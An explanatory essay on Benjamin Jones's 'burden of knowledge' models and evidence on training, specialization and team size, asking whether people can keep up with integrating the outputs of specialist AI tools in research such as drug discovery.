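# The burden of knowledge and the limits on people combining the outputs of specialist AI

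## The question: can people combine what specialist AI tools produce?

The burden of knowledge is the growing amount a newcomer must learn before they can add to a field. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008) that it drives successive generations of researchers into longer training, narrower expertise and larger teams. Some AI programs now do one piece of specialist work on a scale no person could match, so they produce results faster than anyone can learn to interpret them. People still decide what the results mean taken together. Which AI systems are worth building depends partly on whether people can keep up with that job and, if they can't, what would have to take over from them.

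### One drug project, several tools

A search for a liver-cancer drug shows what combining the tools' outputs involves. *AlphaFold accelerates artificial intelligence powered drug discovery* (Ren, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a project at Insilico Medicine to find a small molecule that would block a protein active in the disease. The company largely used its own software, so this is a vendor's account. Its program PandaOmics ranked candidate proteins using the scientific literature and data on gene activity in tumours. The team chose CDK20, which had no measured structure available, but AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, had already predicted one. Another Insilico program, Chemistry42, then designed molecules to fit a pocket in that predicted shape.

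People made decisions between each program and the next. The team went through a list of twenty proteins by hand before choosing CDK20. AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to each part of a predicted structure, and the score was very low for the tail at one end of CDK20. That would hardly matter for many purposes, but the tail lay in the pocket where the drug would have to bind, so Ren and colleagues cut it off and gave Chemistry42 the rest. Anyone can read a low confidence score, but it takes someone who knows what the chemists plan to do with the structure to see that the score is a problem for that use. Chemistry42 produced 8,918 designs. These were reduced to 54 by sorting them into families and using docking software, which estimates how well a molecule fits a protein. The team had seven of the 54 made and tested. A later review, *Redefining drug discovery*, classes the project as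 a preclinical proof of concept, not as evidence that a drug works in patients.

Ren and colleagues did not use a tool to predict the toxicity of their molecules at that stage. Adding one would have created another problem of combining outputs. *The Dose Makes the Poison* (Franz and Erichson, 2026) describes this problem for a different cancer target, the enzyme PARP1. A potency predictor estimates the concentration at which a molecule blocks its target. A toxicity predictor may estimate the concentration at which the same molecule blocks something it should leave alone, such as hERG, a heart channel whose blockage can disturb the heartbeat. These two numbers are not enough to determine whether the molecule is safe, because safety depends on how much of it is in the body, which depends on the dose. The dose needed depends in turn on potency and on how the body absorbs the drug, binds it to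 proteins in the blood and clears it.

Franz and Erichson therefore start by finding the smallest dose that keeps the drug at its effective concentration right up to the next dose. At that dose they calculate a safety margin:

safety margin = concentration that blocks the unintended protein ÷ concentration the drug reaches in the body

A margin below one is a warning. In an invented example, a molecule blocks its target at a concentration of 10 units and hERG only at 300, a thirtyfold gap that looks comfortable. But the body clears the molecule so fast that its level must climb to 400 shortly after each dose to still be at 10 before the next. The margin at the peak is therefore 300/400, or 0.75, and the molecule is a danger to the heart even though it looked fine on both predictions.

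Other researchers had already reported a few molecules that act on CDK20, but nobody knew which of the new designs would work. The project therefore went past the knowledge frontier, the point in a field beyond which nobody yet knows the answer. Working there takes specialization, since tumour biology, protein structure, medicinal chemistry and toxicology each require their own training. Integration connects these specialties by selecting, translating, checking and reconciling their results so that they support one conclusion or decision. Cutting off the tail of CDK20 was integration, and so is working out a safety margin. The integrator is the person, team or AI system that does this work.

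AlphaFold is an example of narrow AI, a system that performs one kind of task, however well. General AI would be competent across most cognitive tasks and able to move between fields. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through its own sequence of actions instead of only answering questions, and developers can build one largely out of narrow parts. AgentD, described in *Large Language Model Agent for Modular Task Execution in Drug Discovery* (2025), uses a language model to call separate tools that generate molecules, predict their properties and model how they fit against a protein. It then uses the predicted properties to propose changes to the molecules. So an agent can carry work between tools without being competent at much outside drug design.

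### The argument in steps

The case for expecting trouble runs as follows.

1. Problems at the frontier draw on many specialties. For a cancer drug, Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, lists identifying the mutation, determining the structure and function of the protein, following the chemical modifications that affect its activity, and testing a compound in cells, animals and people, with specialized methods along the way.
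2. One person can learn only a limited amount in a working life. Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, quotes Einstein on this from 1932: "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited."
3. Narrow AI tools add specialist results without combining them.
4. People therefore have to do the integration. Since tools can multiply results faster than people can extend their own understanding, human integration becomes the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets the pace, so that adding more of the others barely raises output.
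5. The conclusion holds unless an AI system takes the integration over.

A team can divide up the learning, so nobody at Insilico had to be both a tumour biologist and a chemist. But team members still have to explain their results to each other, which is part of integration. The limit on what one person can learn therefore also limits how much colleagues can get across. The argument alone doesn't settle whether this is a mild inconvenience or a crippling one.

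The premise about narrow tools is weaker than it looks. Franz and Erichson ran a simulation of how a drug moves through the body. The software is very narrow, yet it combines separate predictions about potency, absorption, clearance and toxicity into a dose and a safety margin. This was possible because pharmacologists already understood how those quantities depend on each other and could put the dependence into equations. The inputs are still predictions, and Franz and Erichson had no laboratory confirmation of the outputs. Where specialists understand a connection that well, a narrow tool can take over the combining. At the frontier, often nobody understands the connections yet, so the premise is stronger there.

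Human integration may also not be the scarcest input. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them, and point out that a bottleneck at any stage can limit the productivity of the whole. The Insilico team's seven molecules are an example. If synthesis and testing had been free and instant, the team could have made all 8,918 designs and used laboratory tests to find the best one. Careful selection mattered so much because making and testing molecules is expensive. Some of what looks like a shortage of human judgment is really a shortage of laboratory capacity, and researchers need to distinguish the two before attributing a bottleneck to human integration.

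### Slowing the work, capping it, and needing general AI

Even if research is limited mainly by people's ability to combine what the tools produce, at least three conclusions could follow. The weakest is that people slow research down. A stronger one is that people cap what research can achieve, however good the tools become. The strongest adds that only general AI can lift that cap. Each claim needs more support than the one before it, and evidence that people slow research down does little to support the other two.

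Some arithmetic from Jones makes the slowdown precise. In his 2025 model the rate of progress depends on a kind of average over all the tasks in a research project:

rate of progress ∝ (average of rᶿ)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of a task and θ describes how far plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. With θ = 1 this is the ordinary average, and a huge gain in any task greatly raises the total. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic average, in which low values dominate, and as θ falls further the total approaches the output of the weakest task. Jones gave his audience an example using the harmonic average. Every task starts with an output of one, and then machines become infinitely productive at half of them. The average rises to two. If people kept only a tenth of the tasks, it would rise to ten. Both calculations assume that each task's budget stays the same. In the 2025 model a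 laboratory moves its budget towards the tasks that people still do, and the gains are much larger. If people and machines initially cost the same per unit of output, the gain is fourfold when people keep half the tasks and a hundredfold when they keep a tenth. The gains are still limited as long as people keep some fixed share of the work, but the limit is high when that share is small.

This ceiling only limits speed, though. Research that goes only four times as fast as before still gets its results eventually, so this arithmetic doesn't support the idea that people cap what research can achieve. For anyone with a deadline, including a patient, the delay can have the same effect as a cap. A real cap would need a problem that requires more understanding at one time than any person can hold, or more learning to reach the frontier than fits in a career, with no way to divide that understanding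 or learning among colleagues. Such problems may exist, but the CDK20 project isn't one of them, since the people involved did divide it up.

The general-AI claim further requires that no narrower remedy would be enough. Candidates include better-organized teams, more tools like the dose simulation, and agents built from narrow parts. The claim also depends on what "general" means. Agrawal and colleagues reserve the term artificial general intelligence for a non-human system that matches people across essentially all tasks, including tasks of judgment, which is a much higher bar than competence across most cognitive tasks. Someone might reasonably believe that integration requires a system able to move between fields but doubt that it requires one equal to people at everything.

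The three claims need different evidence. For the slowdown, the cleanest test is to add tools while holding the number of people fixed, then add people while holding the tools fixed, and see which raises output. Jones proposes similar experiments that would break a research goal into tasks, measure which of them AI can do and at what cost, and vary the inputs to estimate θ. It would also help to know people's span, which is the number of workers, human or AI, whose questions or outputs one person can handle. If results pile up unread once a person supervises more than a handful of tools, that would suggest integration is causing the slowdown, but a backlog of results waiting for a laboratory would not.

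Evidence for a cap is harder to find. When good teams have failed to solve a problem for decades, the reason may be that nobody has done a necessary experiment, or that people are slow rather than unable. The strongest evidence would be a case where capable teams had time and access to all the specialist results and still failed, and a different integrator then succeeded using the same results. Even then, a better-organized team might have succeeded.

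A test of whether only general AI can combine specialist results would give the same results to a human team with narrow tools, an agent assembled from narrow parts, and a broadly capable model, and ask each for a decision that can be checked later. If either of the first two succeeded even once on a problem that had defeated people working without such help, that would refute the claim that only general AI can solve that problem. If only the broad model succeeded, that would support the claim but not prove it, because people might not have tried hard enough with the alternatives.

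Broadly capable models already exist in 2026, so the practical question is partly which systems to build and which work to leave to people. Jones contrasts AlphaFold, which only predicts protein shapes, with ChatGPT and Claude, which will discuss almost any subject. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, think AI could in principle lower two of the barriers behind the argument, the expanding frontier and the fragmentation of disciplines, by making unfamiliar knowledge easier to navigate. Jones sees the appeal. As an economist, he can talk to ChatGPT about quantum mechanics and seem to be learning something, but mistakes are very hard to check outside one's own expertise. If nobody on a drug project can tell whether a model has correctly combined the toxicity figures with the dose, the team still hasn't done the checking that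 integration requires, however good the answer sounds.

Developers of drug-design software are already making this choice in different ways. *CAi Copilot* (2026) presents a system that plans and runs the molecular design work and gathers evidence on each candidate for experts to review. In *MADDIE* (2026), a component called the Orchestrator keeps the pool of candidates and decides which to pursue, while a human expert mainly verifies the quality of the molecules. Its developers suggest that experts could also steer it with occasional judgments. The engineer Eric Drexler and others have proposed ways to divide such work between specialized systems and people. Agrawal and colleagues expect people to stay involved because research needs judgment, which they define to include what is worth wanting as well as what is the case. For example, a correct safety margin doesn't settle how much risk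 to the heart a patient with liver cancer should accept. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming people will still be needed for such judgment over about the next ten years, and that AI might eventually acquire human-level judgment too.

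## Why accumulated knowledge leads to longer training and narrower expertise

The Insilico team got around the limits on what one person can learn by dividing the learning among its members. Jones built a mathematical model of why researchers divide learning more as knowledge accumulates, and what they lose by doing so. Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and Jones adds that "one must first climb up their backs". The knowledge in someone's head can't be transferred to the next generation the way ownership of a factory can, so each newcomer has to start again from very little.

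The invention of the microprocessor is an example of narrow expertise. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip design. Federico Faggin did, and by one account he was probably the only person in the world who did.

### Knowledge on a circle

The model divides research into areas of application, such as aircraft or drugs, each with its own underlying knowledge. For aircraft this includes fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science, and for drugs it includes immunology and protein synthesis. Jones represents an area's underlying knowledge as a circle with a circumference of one. A future researcher makes a lifelong choice of an area, a point on its circle, and an arc running clockwise from that point. The length of the arc, b, is the researcher's breadth of expertise, the share of the area's underlying knowledge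 that they master.

Depth of knowledge, D, is how much existing knowledge lies beneath the frontier. It rises with the economy's productivity, X, which is output per production worker:

D = X^δ

If δ is 0.8, a 1% rise in productivity makes the field about 0.8% deeper. Jones also multiplies depth by a constant for each area, since aircraft presumably rest on more knowledge than amusement devices do. A researcher with breadth b has to learn an amount bD, at a cost of

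E = (bD)^ε

With ε = 2, learning twice as much costs four times as much.

In return, the researcher gets ideas, each of which adds a fixed amount to productivity. They arrive at a rate proportional to

X^χ × L^(−σ) × b^β

Here χ is the effect, positive or negative, of existing technology on finding ideas. L is the number of researchers in the same specialty. These researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and σ (between zero and one) measures how much this crowding slows each of them down. The last term means that people with broader knowledge have more ideas because, Jones argues, they have more facts, theories and methods to combine.

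Jones assumes that carrying out an idea takes all the knowledge on the circle, so a researcher with an idea recruits just enough colleagues to cover the rest. If each researcher covers a fraction b of the circle, the team size is 1/b, rounded up. For example, researchers who each cover 0.4 of the circle work in teams of three.

### Why education grows but breadth can shrink

People in the model can also take ordinary production jobs, where wages rise with productivity. If research paid better, more people would enter it, and crowding would lower researchers' incomes. Lifetime incomes in the two careers therefore end up equal, and researchers' incomes grow as fast as productivity.

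How much of their income do researchers spend on education? Widening their expertise by 1% raises their research earnings by β% and their education costs by ε%. They keep widening until the extra earnings only just cover the extra cost:

β × lifetime research earnings = ε × E

Education thus takes a constant share of earnings, β/ε, which is a quarter if β = 0.5 and ε = 2. Since earnings grow with productivity, so does spending on education. It would grow even if the frontier never moved further away, because a richer economy makes expertise worth more. Longer training alone is therefore weak evidence of a growing burden of knowledge. But if depth did not increase, people who bought more education would become broader. Jones argues that more education combined with narrower expertise is hard to explain without a growing burden.

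By the same reasoning, education is equal across fields within one generation. Newcomers can choose between drugs and aircraft, so incomes even out between the two, and since education is a constant share of income, it evens out too. In a field twice as deep, the same education covers half as much of the circle. If researchers in the shallower field have a breadth of 0.4 and work in threes, those in the deeper one have a breadth of 0.2 and work in fives. The deeper field also attracts fewer people, and the reduced crowding makes up for their narrowness. With β = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, it would have less than a fifth as many researchers as an equally promising field half as deep. Jones needed to explain this combination of equal education and unequal breadth, since inventors in his patent data first patent at much the same age whatever their technology.

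Over time, breadth depends on whether education keeps up with depth. Rearranging the cost formula gives

b = E^(1/ε) ÷ D

Education spending grows in proportion to X, so the numerator of the expression for breadth grows as X^(1/ε), while the denominator grows as X^δ. Breadth therefore shrinks only if δ is greater than 1/ε, which means that knowledge must accumulate faster than people's growing education budgets let them learn it.

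Suppose ε = 2, δ = 0.8 and productivity doubles. All the values in this example are invented.

| | Before | After productivity doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Education spending (relative) | 1 | 2 |
| Amount one researcher learns (relative) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Depth of knowledge (relative) | 1 | 1.74 |
| Breadth of expertise | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| Team size | 3 | 4 |

Each researcher in the later generation knows 41% more than one in the earlier generation, but a smaller share of what there is to know.

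In this model, training becomes more expensive but not longer, because researchers pay for their education all at once and start work immediately. Jones adds training time in an appendix to a 2005 version of the model. Training then lasts α × ln(bD) years, so every doubling of the amount learned adds the same number of years. If α is 10, the increase in the table adds about three and a half years.

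### The effect on growth

Jones looks at a steady path on which productivity grows at a constant rate g, and the number of researchers grows as fast as the population, at rate n. Each year's gain in productivity is the number of researchers multiplied by what each contributes. For g to stay constant, that gain has to grow at rate g as well. Adding up the growth of its parts gives

g = n − σn + χg − β(δ − 1/ε)g

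The terms on the right are the growth in the number of researchers, the loss to crowding, the effect of existing technology, and the loss from narrowing. Collecting the g terms gives Jones's formula:

g = (1 − σ)n / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε))

If the population grew by 1% a year, with σ = 0.2, χ = 0 and β = 0.5, productivity would grow by 0.80% a year if breadth held steady and by about 0.70% with the narrowing in the table. Over a century, productivity would rise 2.0-fold instead of 2.2-fold, which is a fairly small difference. Narrowing would do more harm if β were larger, because β measures how much a researcher's ideas depend on breadth.

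Longer training also slows growth by taking up years that people could have spent on research. In the 2005 appendix, Jones gives a formula for the case where training time changes but breadth doesn't. With α at 10 and a death rate of 2% a year, the extra training alone would lower growth from 0.80% to about 0.70%.

Both effects slow research, but this model doesn't support the stronger claim that people's limits cap what research can achieve. In the example, each time productivity doubles, narrowing reduces the number of ideas each new researcher has by about 10%, and population growth makes up for the loss. If the population stopped growing, the formula would give a growth rate of zero whether or not expertise narrowed. Even then, productivity could rise by ever smaller percentages.

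### A heavier burden or fewer ideas left

Economists had already offered another reason why innovation might get harder, known as fishing out. Researchers find the easy ideas first, leaving ones that are rarer or harder to reach. Jones's formula represents this with a negative χ. If breadth held steady and χ were −0.15, growth in the example would be 0.70%, the same as with narrowing and no fishing out. We therefore can't tell from growth figures which explanation is right. They could also both be true, in which case growth in the example would be about 0.62%.

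Unlike the burden of knowledge, fishing out gives researchers no reason to specialize more narrowly or form larger teams. In the model, it lowers the growth rate and so affects how quickly breadth changes, but whether breadth shrinks at all still depends on δ and ε. This is why Jones turned to evidence about individual inventors. The distinction also matters for remedies, because better teaching would help researchers who can't reach the frontier but wouldn't restore ideas that others have already found.

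Jones allows that ideas may seem to be running out because of the burden of knowledge. On this view, the ideas are still there, but researchers have become too specialized to think of them as often.

### Free teamwork, and knowledge that nobody can divide

As a benchmark, Jones's 2008 model assumes that forming and running a team takes no effort, which leaves out the work of integration. In the model, the chip designer understands the architect at once, nobody has to check anyone else's results, and growth is lost only because narrower people have fewer ideas. If teamwork took effort, researchers would have a reason to stay broader so that they needed fewer colleagues. The model therefore probably overstates how far people narrow, and it omits any effort their larger teams use up.

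The assumption that every idea needs the whole circle of knowledge matters less. Designing a better wing, for example, may require nothing from whole areas of aircraft engineering. In the 2005 version, each idea needs a random share of the circle, and the growth formula is the same because team size has no effect on output when teamwork is costless. Teams still grow as researchers' expertise narrows, unless the scope of their ideas shrinks just as fast. Recent data fit the general picture of larger teams drawing on a similar range of knowledge. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) estimates that scientific teams grew by 37.3% between 2010 and 2022, while the breadth of the knowledge that papers cited stayed stable or widened slightly.

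Because teamwork is free in Jones's model and researchers can narrow without limit, they can always divide a field into narrower specialties and combine their work, however deep the field becomes. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2011), by the psychologist Alex Mesoudi, leaves out this possibility, and innovation in its model eventually stops. The simulated people have a fixed amount of effort to use over their lifetimes, set at 1,000 units in one group of runs. They first copy what the previous generation knew, at 5 units per item, and must learn the items in order because later ones build on earlier ones. They use any remaining effort to try to find new items, at 10 units per attempt. As knowledge accumulates, copying takes more of their effort until none is left for innovation. With 1,000 units, even someone who did nothing but copy could learn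 only 200 items.

A larger population raises this ceiling at first, because someone is more likely to find a good solution. When everyone copies the best available version of each item, adding people stops helping at about 100, since each person still has to learn the whole sequence.

Mesoudi's model produces a cap and Jones's a slowdown largely because of this difference in how they treat the division of knowledge. Real research falls somewhere between them. A medicinal chemist can leave the study of tumours to a colleague, but must personally learn basic chemistry before advanced chemistry. Whether a field has a cap depends on the length of its longest sequence of learning that can't be divided among people, which neither model measures.

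### Can better theories and tools shorten the climb?

Jones's 2008 model also assumes that fields only get deeper. Maxwell Tabarrok objects in *against the burden of knowledge* that new discoveries often make old knowledge unnecessary. His favourite example is Ptolemaic astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre and explained the apparent backward motion of planets with extra loops called epicycles. Tabarrok argues that by the fifteenth century, learning and improving this system took a lifetime. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre. His system at first made worse predictions than the well-tuned old one, but astronomers could improve it by changing circles into ellipses, which required none of the accumulated detail about epicycles.

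New theories can make old knowledge unnecessary, which is a good objection to the idea that the burden must always grow, but it is less clear how often old knowledge disappears completely. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics a century after Einstein, because it is simpler and accurate enough for most purposes. The person who replaces a theory usually has to know the old one, if only to show that the new one is better, so it is mainly later generations who have less to learn.

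Jones's model allows for this objection. In the 2005 version, he makes no assumption about whether δ is positive, and says that new ideas may replace or simplify old ones. If they did so regularly, δ would be lower. In the example, breadth would stay constant at δ = 0.5 and increase as knowledge advanced at any lower value. A single revolution would instead reduce depth once. Suppose it removed a quarter of what researchers had to learn after the doubling in the table. Breadth would rise from 0.325 to 0.43, and team size would fall from four back to three. If δ stayed at 0.8, breadth would then start shrinking again, but it would return to 0.325 only after productivity had risen another 2.6-fold, which would take well over a century at 0.70% a year. Even occasional revolutions could therefore hold off narrowing for a long time if the underlying trend is as gentle as in this example.

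Quantum mechanics is probably the best-documented candidate for such a revolution. In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, Jones and Weinberg (2011) found that the age at which Nobel laureates did their greatest work shifted especially sharply in physics around the time quantum mechanics emerged. The share of physics laureates who did their prize-winning work by the age of 30 peaked at 31% in 1923, according to Live Science's *The Stroke of Genius Strikes Later in Modern Life*. Bruce Weinberg attributed this to older theories becoming less relevant, and said young physicists may have benefited from never having learned them. Any future revolutions "may make people younger yet again," according to Scientific American's report on the study.

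The laureates may have been young partly because of the kind of physics they were doing, and not only because they had less to learn. Kellogg School of Management (2011) reports that great contributions in physics were most likely to be theoretical in 1933, and younger scientists tend to do better at theory than at experiments, which draw on more accumulated knowledge. The pattern didn't last. Most laureates early in the century had their doctorates by 25, but by the end of the century almost none in physics or chemistry did.

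Mathematics looks less compressible than astronomy. Mesoudi compared the order in which British students learn mathematical ideas with the order in which people discovered them, and the two match closely. Students learn arithmetic at ages 5 to 7, calculus at 16 to 18, and measure theory, which dates from about 1900, at 22 at the earliest. Schools drop inferior methods, such as the Babylonian system of counting in sixties, but they have mostly not found a way to teach calculus without algebra.

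Mesoudi also simulated what happens when accumulated knowledge makes further learning and innovation easier. Even when both initially required a normally prohibitive amount of effort, knowledge grew slowly at first and then very quickly. It eventually levelled off because he set a minimum effort of one unit per item. Without that minimum, it would have grown forever. Easier learning can therefore greatly raise the limit on knowledge, but whether it removes the limit depends on whether learning always takes some minimum effort.

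Tabarrok also argues that researchers can use knowledge they don't have by buying tools. A programmer can use a laptop without knowing the physics behind its chips, and a biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one. In the model, a good tool covers part of the circle that the team would otherwise have to cover itself. How much it covers depends on how far the user can rely on it without understanding it. The Insilico team used AlphaFold instead of determining a structure itself, but it still had to decide which part of the prediction to use.

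Better teaching would also help, and so might AI if it makes unfamiliar fields easier to learn. In the example, halving the effort needed to learn a given amount would raise breadth from 0.325 to about 0.46. Jones thinks that better teaching could in principle outpace the growth of knowledge, although he suspects that physiology limits how fast people can learn. The improvements would also have to continue, because holding breadth steady in the example requires the effort needed to learn a given amount to fall by about a third every time productivity doubles.

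## Evidence on training, specialization and team size

Jones built his model to explain patterns he had found in American patents. His data cover 2.9 million patents granted between 1963 and 1999. For the 2.1 million granted from 1975 onwards, the data also include the inventors' names and the earlier patents each one cites. He measured team size by counting the names, and found that the average rose from 1.73 inventors per patent in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period. Patent records don't show training or breadth of expertise, so he measured these indirectly.

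### Starting later

Jones measured training by the age at which an inventor first patented. Patents don't give birth dates, so he looked inventors up on AnyBirthday.com, which held the birth dates of 135 million Americans. The site needed a name and a zip code. Of the 224,152 inventors who had given a zip code, it returned a unique match for 56,281.

The sample covers only 7.5% of US inventors and leans towards people who worked independently at some point. This is because patents include an inventor's zip code only if the inventor still owns the rights when the patent office grants the patent, and by then an employer usually does. However, companies own these inventors' other patents about as often as they own anyone else's, and adjusting for ownership and team size barely changed the results on age.

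The age trend comes from far fewer people. The data only name inventors from 1975 on, so a 50-year-old who first appears in 1976 may have been patenting for decades. To avoid this problem, Jones kept only inventors who first appeared in 1985 or later and were between 25 and 35 at the time, which left 6,541. Their average age at first appearance rose by 0.66 years per decade.

The age limits could distort this figure in either direction. They exclude anyone whose first patent came after age 35, which would understate the delay. But they make the average depend on how many people of each age there are. In the late 1990s the last baby boomers were in their thirties, while the smaller generation behind them was reaching its mid-twenties. That would raise the average a little even if nobody was starting later, and Jones's adjustments for technology, ownership and team size don't remove the effect.

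A companion study, Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, does adjust for an ageing population. It covers 547 Nobel laureates and 286 inventors listed in two almanacs of technology, and uses their age when they did the work, not when they won a prize for it. Over the twentieth century that age rose by about six years, or about eight after adjusting for field and country of birth. To find out how much of this was due to ageing, Jones used the relationship

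chance that an achievement came from someone aged a ∝ share of the population aged a × average potential at age a

If a country has more 50-year-olds, more of its great work will come from 50-year-olds, even if age affects ability as it did before. Jones used census population shares to estimate how the American innovators' potential had changed. Population ageing accounted for about three of the eight years, and changes in potential for about five. Almost all of the changes in potential were at the start of the career. Innovators began active work at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000, and didn't make up for the later start by doing more later in life. He estimates that this reduced an innovator's lifetime potential by 30%, other things equal. If population ageing explained the same proportion of the trend among ordinary inventors, it would leave about 0.4 years per decade unexplained.

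Longer training is an obvious possible explanation, since the age at which laureates received their highest degree rose by about four years over the century. The world wars provide a better test of whether training matters, because it was largely chance which future laureates were between their first degree and their doctorate when war broke out in 1914 or 1939. Those who were at that stage received their doctorates about two years later than they otherwise would have. Those interrupted by the Second World War also did their great work two to three years later, but the First World War had little effect on when laureates did theirs. It seems that even exceptional people have to make up the training they miss. The wars don't explain why training became longer in peacetime.

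The delay could also have causes unrelated to the amount of knowledge. People who expect to live longer have more years to benefit from education. Jones doubts that this matters much, because a ten-year-old in 1900 could already expect to live past 60, and few people do great work after that. Funding rules could also cause delay if grants go to researchers with established reputations, because young people would need more time to build a reputation. But prize-winning economists also did their best work at older ages as the century went on, and they rarely needed large grants.

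Longer queues for academic jobs are a harder explanation to dismiss. Since the 1960s, doctorates in the life sciences have been getting longer and postdoctoral posts more common, as we'd expect if people were waiting for permanent positions. Queues are a less convincing explanation for the patent data, because the sample leans towards independent inventors, who don't need to be hired before filing a patent. None of these explanations gives an obvious reason for people to specialize more narrowly while they train for longer.

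### Switching fields less often

Jones measured specialization by how often an inventor's next patent was in a different field from the last one, using the patent office's 414 technology classes. He included only inventors working alone, because a narrow specialist on a team can appear on patents in many fields when colleagues supply the other expertise.

Because the data end in 1999, someone who patented in 1975 had 24 years to patent again, while someone who patented in 1997 had only two. Inventors switch fields more often after long gaps, so switching would appear to decline even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Jones therefore used only pairs of applications made within three years of each other, and only patents granted within three years of application, which meant stopping at 1993. In this group, inventors switched fields 53.5% of the time on average. The rate fell by about 3.4 percentage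 points per decade, which is the basis for his figure of a 6% increase in specialization per decade. When he divided the patents into 36 broader categories, switching fell in 34 of them.

Switching between fields has declined consistently but gently among inventors who work alone, and the decline may partly reflect changes in who works alone. As teams became more common, inventors whose ideas crossed several fields may have been the first to look for partners. That would leave people whose projects fit inside one field working alone, so switching would fall even if no individual had become more specialized.

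### Larger teams in deeper fields, but not older beginners

The burden of knowledge should also produce differences between fields in the same period. Jones used the size of a patent's citation tree as a proxy for the depth of knowledge. He counted the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on back to 1975. Trees get bigger every year as patents accumulate, so he compared each one with others from the same year. He also took logarithms to keep a few enormous trees from dominating.

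Patents with citation trees one standard deviation larger than average had about 0.15 more inventors than those with average trees. At two standard deviations, the difference was about 0.4. Jones found that larger teams made slightly fewer direct citations, which suggests that their trees weren't larger just because they cited more. The relationship with specialization was weaker. Each extra standard deviation went with a fall of only 0.7 percentage points in the chance that a solo inventor would switch fields, or 1.8 points in the later data. Tree size is a crude proxy for how much an inventor has to learn, because it measures how many patents came before. A field where companies patent every minor variation will have large trees whether or not inventors have much to learn.

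Drugs had the largest teams, averaging 2.91 inventors, and amusement devices the smallest, averaging 1.41. But the average age at first patent was nearly the same, at 29.9 for drugs and 29.5 for amusement devices. This is surprising, since drug inventors presumably have more to learn and might be expected to start much later. The average age was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, and a one-standard-deviation increase in tree size added at most 0.1 years. This similarity in age underlies the equal education across fields in Jones's model.

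The result is somewhat less surprising because he included only people who first patented between the ages of 23 and 33, so every average had to fall between those limits. If ages were spread evenly across that range, the average in every field would be 28. When he used the range from 25 to 35 instead, the overall average was 31. This restriction would make any real differences between fields look smaller than they are. Still, if drug inventors typically needed five more years of training than toy inventors, we'd expect a difference of more than 0.4 years.

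### Why teams grow

Teams have also grown in academic research. Jones and two colleagues studied 19.9 million papers published over five decades. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 in 45 years, with increases in 170 of 171 fields. The share of social science papers written by teams rose from 17.5% in 1955 to 51.5% in 2000. The humanities changed much less, and single authors still wrote over 90% of papers there. The trend has continued in US patenting, where Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang (2026) report that teams now produce 80% of patents, up from 45% in 1976.

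Papers by teams are also cited more. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Excluding self-citations typically lowers the ratio by only 5 to 10%. We'd expect this growing advantage if one person could supply less and less of what a good paper needs. But promising projects may also attract more people, and a paper with five authors has five sets of colleagues likely to notice it.

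The reason teams have grown matters for integration. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) discusses a proposal by Jones that teams should evaluate grant applications. If researchers form teams because no one person knows enough to do the work, one person probably doesn't know enough to judge the application. A single reviewer may be fine, though, if researchers form teams to share an expensive machine, because judging the proposal doesn't require the machine.

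More expensive equipment must partly explain the growth of teamwork in fields like particle physics. But it doesn't explain why the share of mathematics papers written by teams rose from 19% to 57%, or why economists and sociologists collaborate more.

Authorship customs may also have changed, so that people who would once have been thanked in the acknowledgements now appear as authors. This is most plausible in large laboratories and less plausible for patents, since US law requires every named inventor to have contributed to the invention. A change in customs also would not make solo inventors switch fields less often or start later.

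Universities may also have encouraged collaboration by asking for more publications. A researcher who shares several projects runs less risk of ending up with nothing than one who works alone on a single project. This can't be the whole explanation, because teams grew in all seven ownership categories that Jones examined, including companies. But patents owned by American non-government institutions gained about 0.39 inventors per decade, while those still owned by their inventors gained only 0.05. If the burden of knowledge were the only cause, independent inventors should have needed more partners too. Perhaps they stick to projects that one person can manage, but the difference still suggests that organizations have a lot to do with whether people form teams.

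Easier communication is a more serious alternative explanation, because it could explain both larger teams and narrower expertise. If it becomes easy to work with a specialist in another city, there is less reason to learn that person's field yourself. But easier communication does not explain longer training, since people who can rely on colleagues for more of the knowledge should, if anything, need less education.

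### Mathematics after the Soviet collapse

These trends all happened over the same decades, so their causes are hard to separate. Agrawal and colleagues found a case where available knowledge rose suddenly in some fields and much less in others. Soviet mathematicians led the world in areas such as partial differential equations, but their government restricted travel and publication abroad, and few Western researchers read Russian. After 1990 their work spread quickly. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then he asked a mathematician from the Soviet Union, who told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

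The study compares the three subfields of theoretical mathematics where Soviet researchers had contributed most with the three where they had contributed least, over the 20 years before and after 1990. It leaves out every paper with a Soviet author, so new partnerships with Soviet mathematicians don't count.

| Average authors per paper | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subfields with the most Soviet work | 1.34 | 1.78 | 0.44 |
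| Subfields with the least Soviet work | 1.26 | 1.55 | 0.29 |

Teams grew in both groups, but in the Soviet-rich subfields they ended up about 8% larger than if they had grown by the same percentage as in the others. The gap between the two groups had been stable before 1990. Email and changing authorship customs affected all of mathematics, so they could explain the result only if they affected the Soviet-rich subfields more, and began to do so only around 1990.

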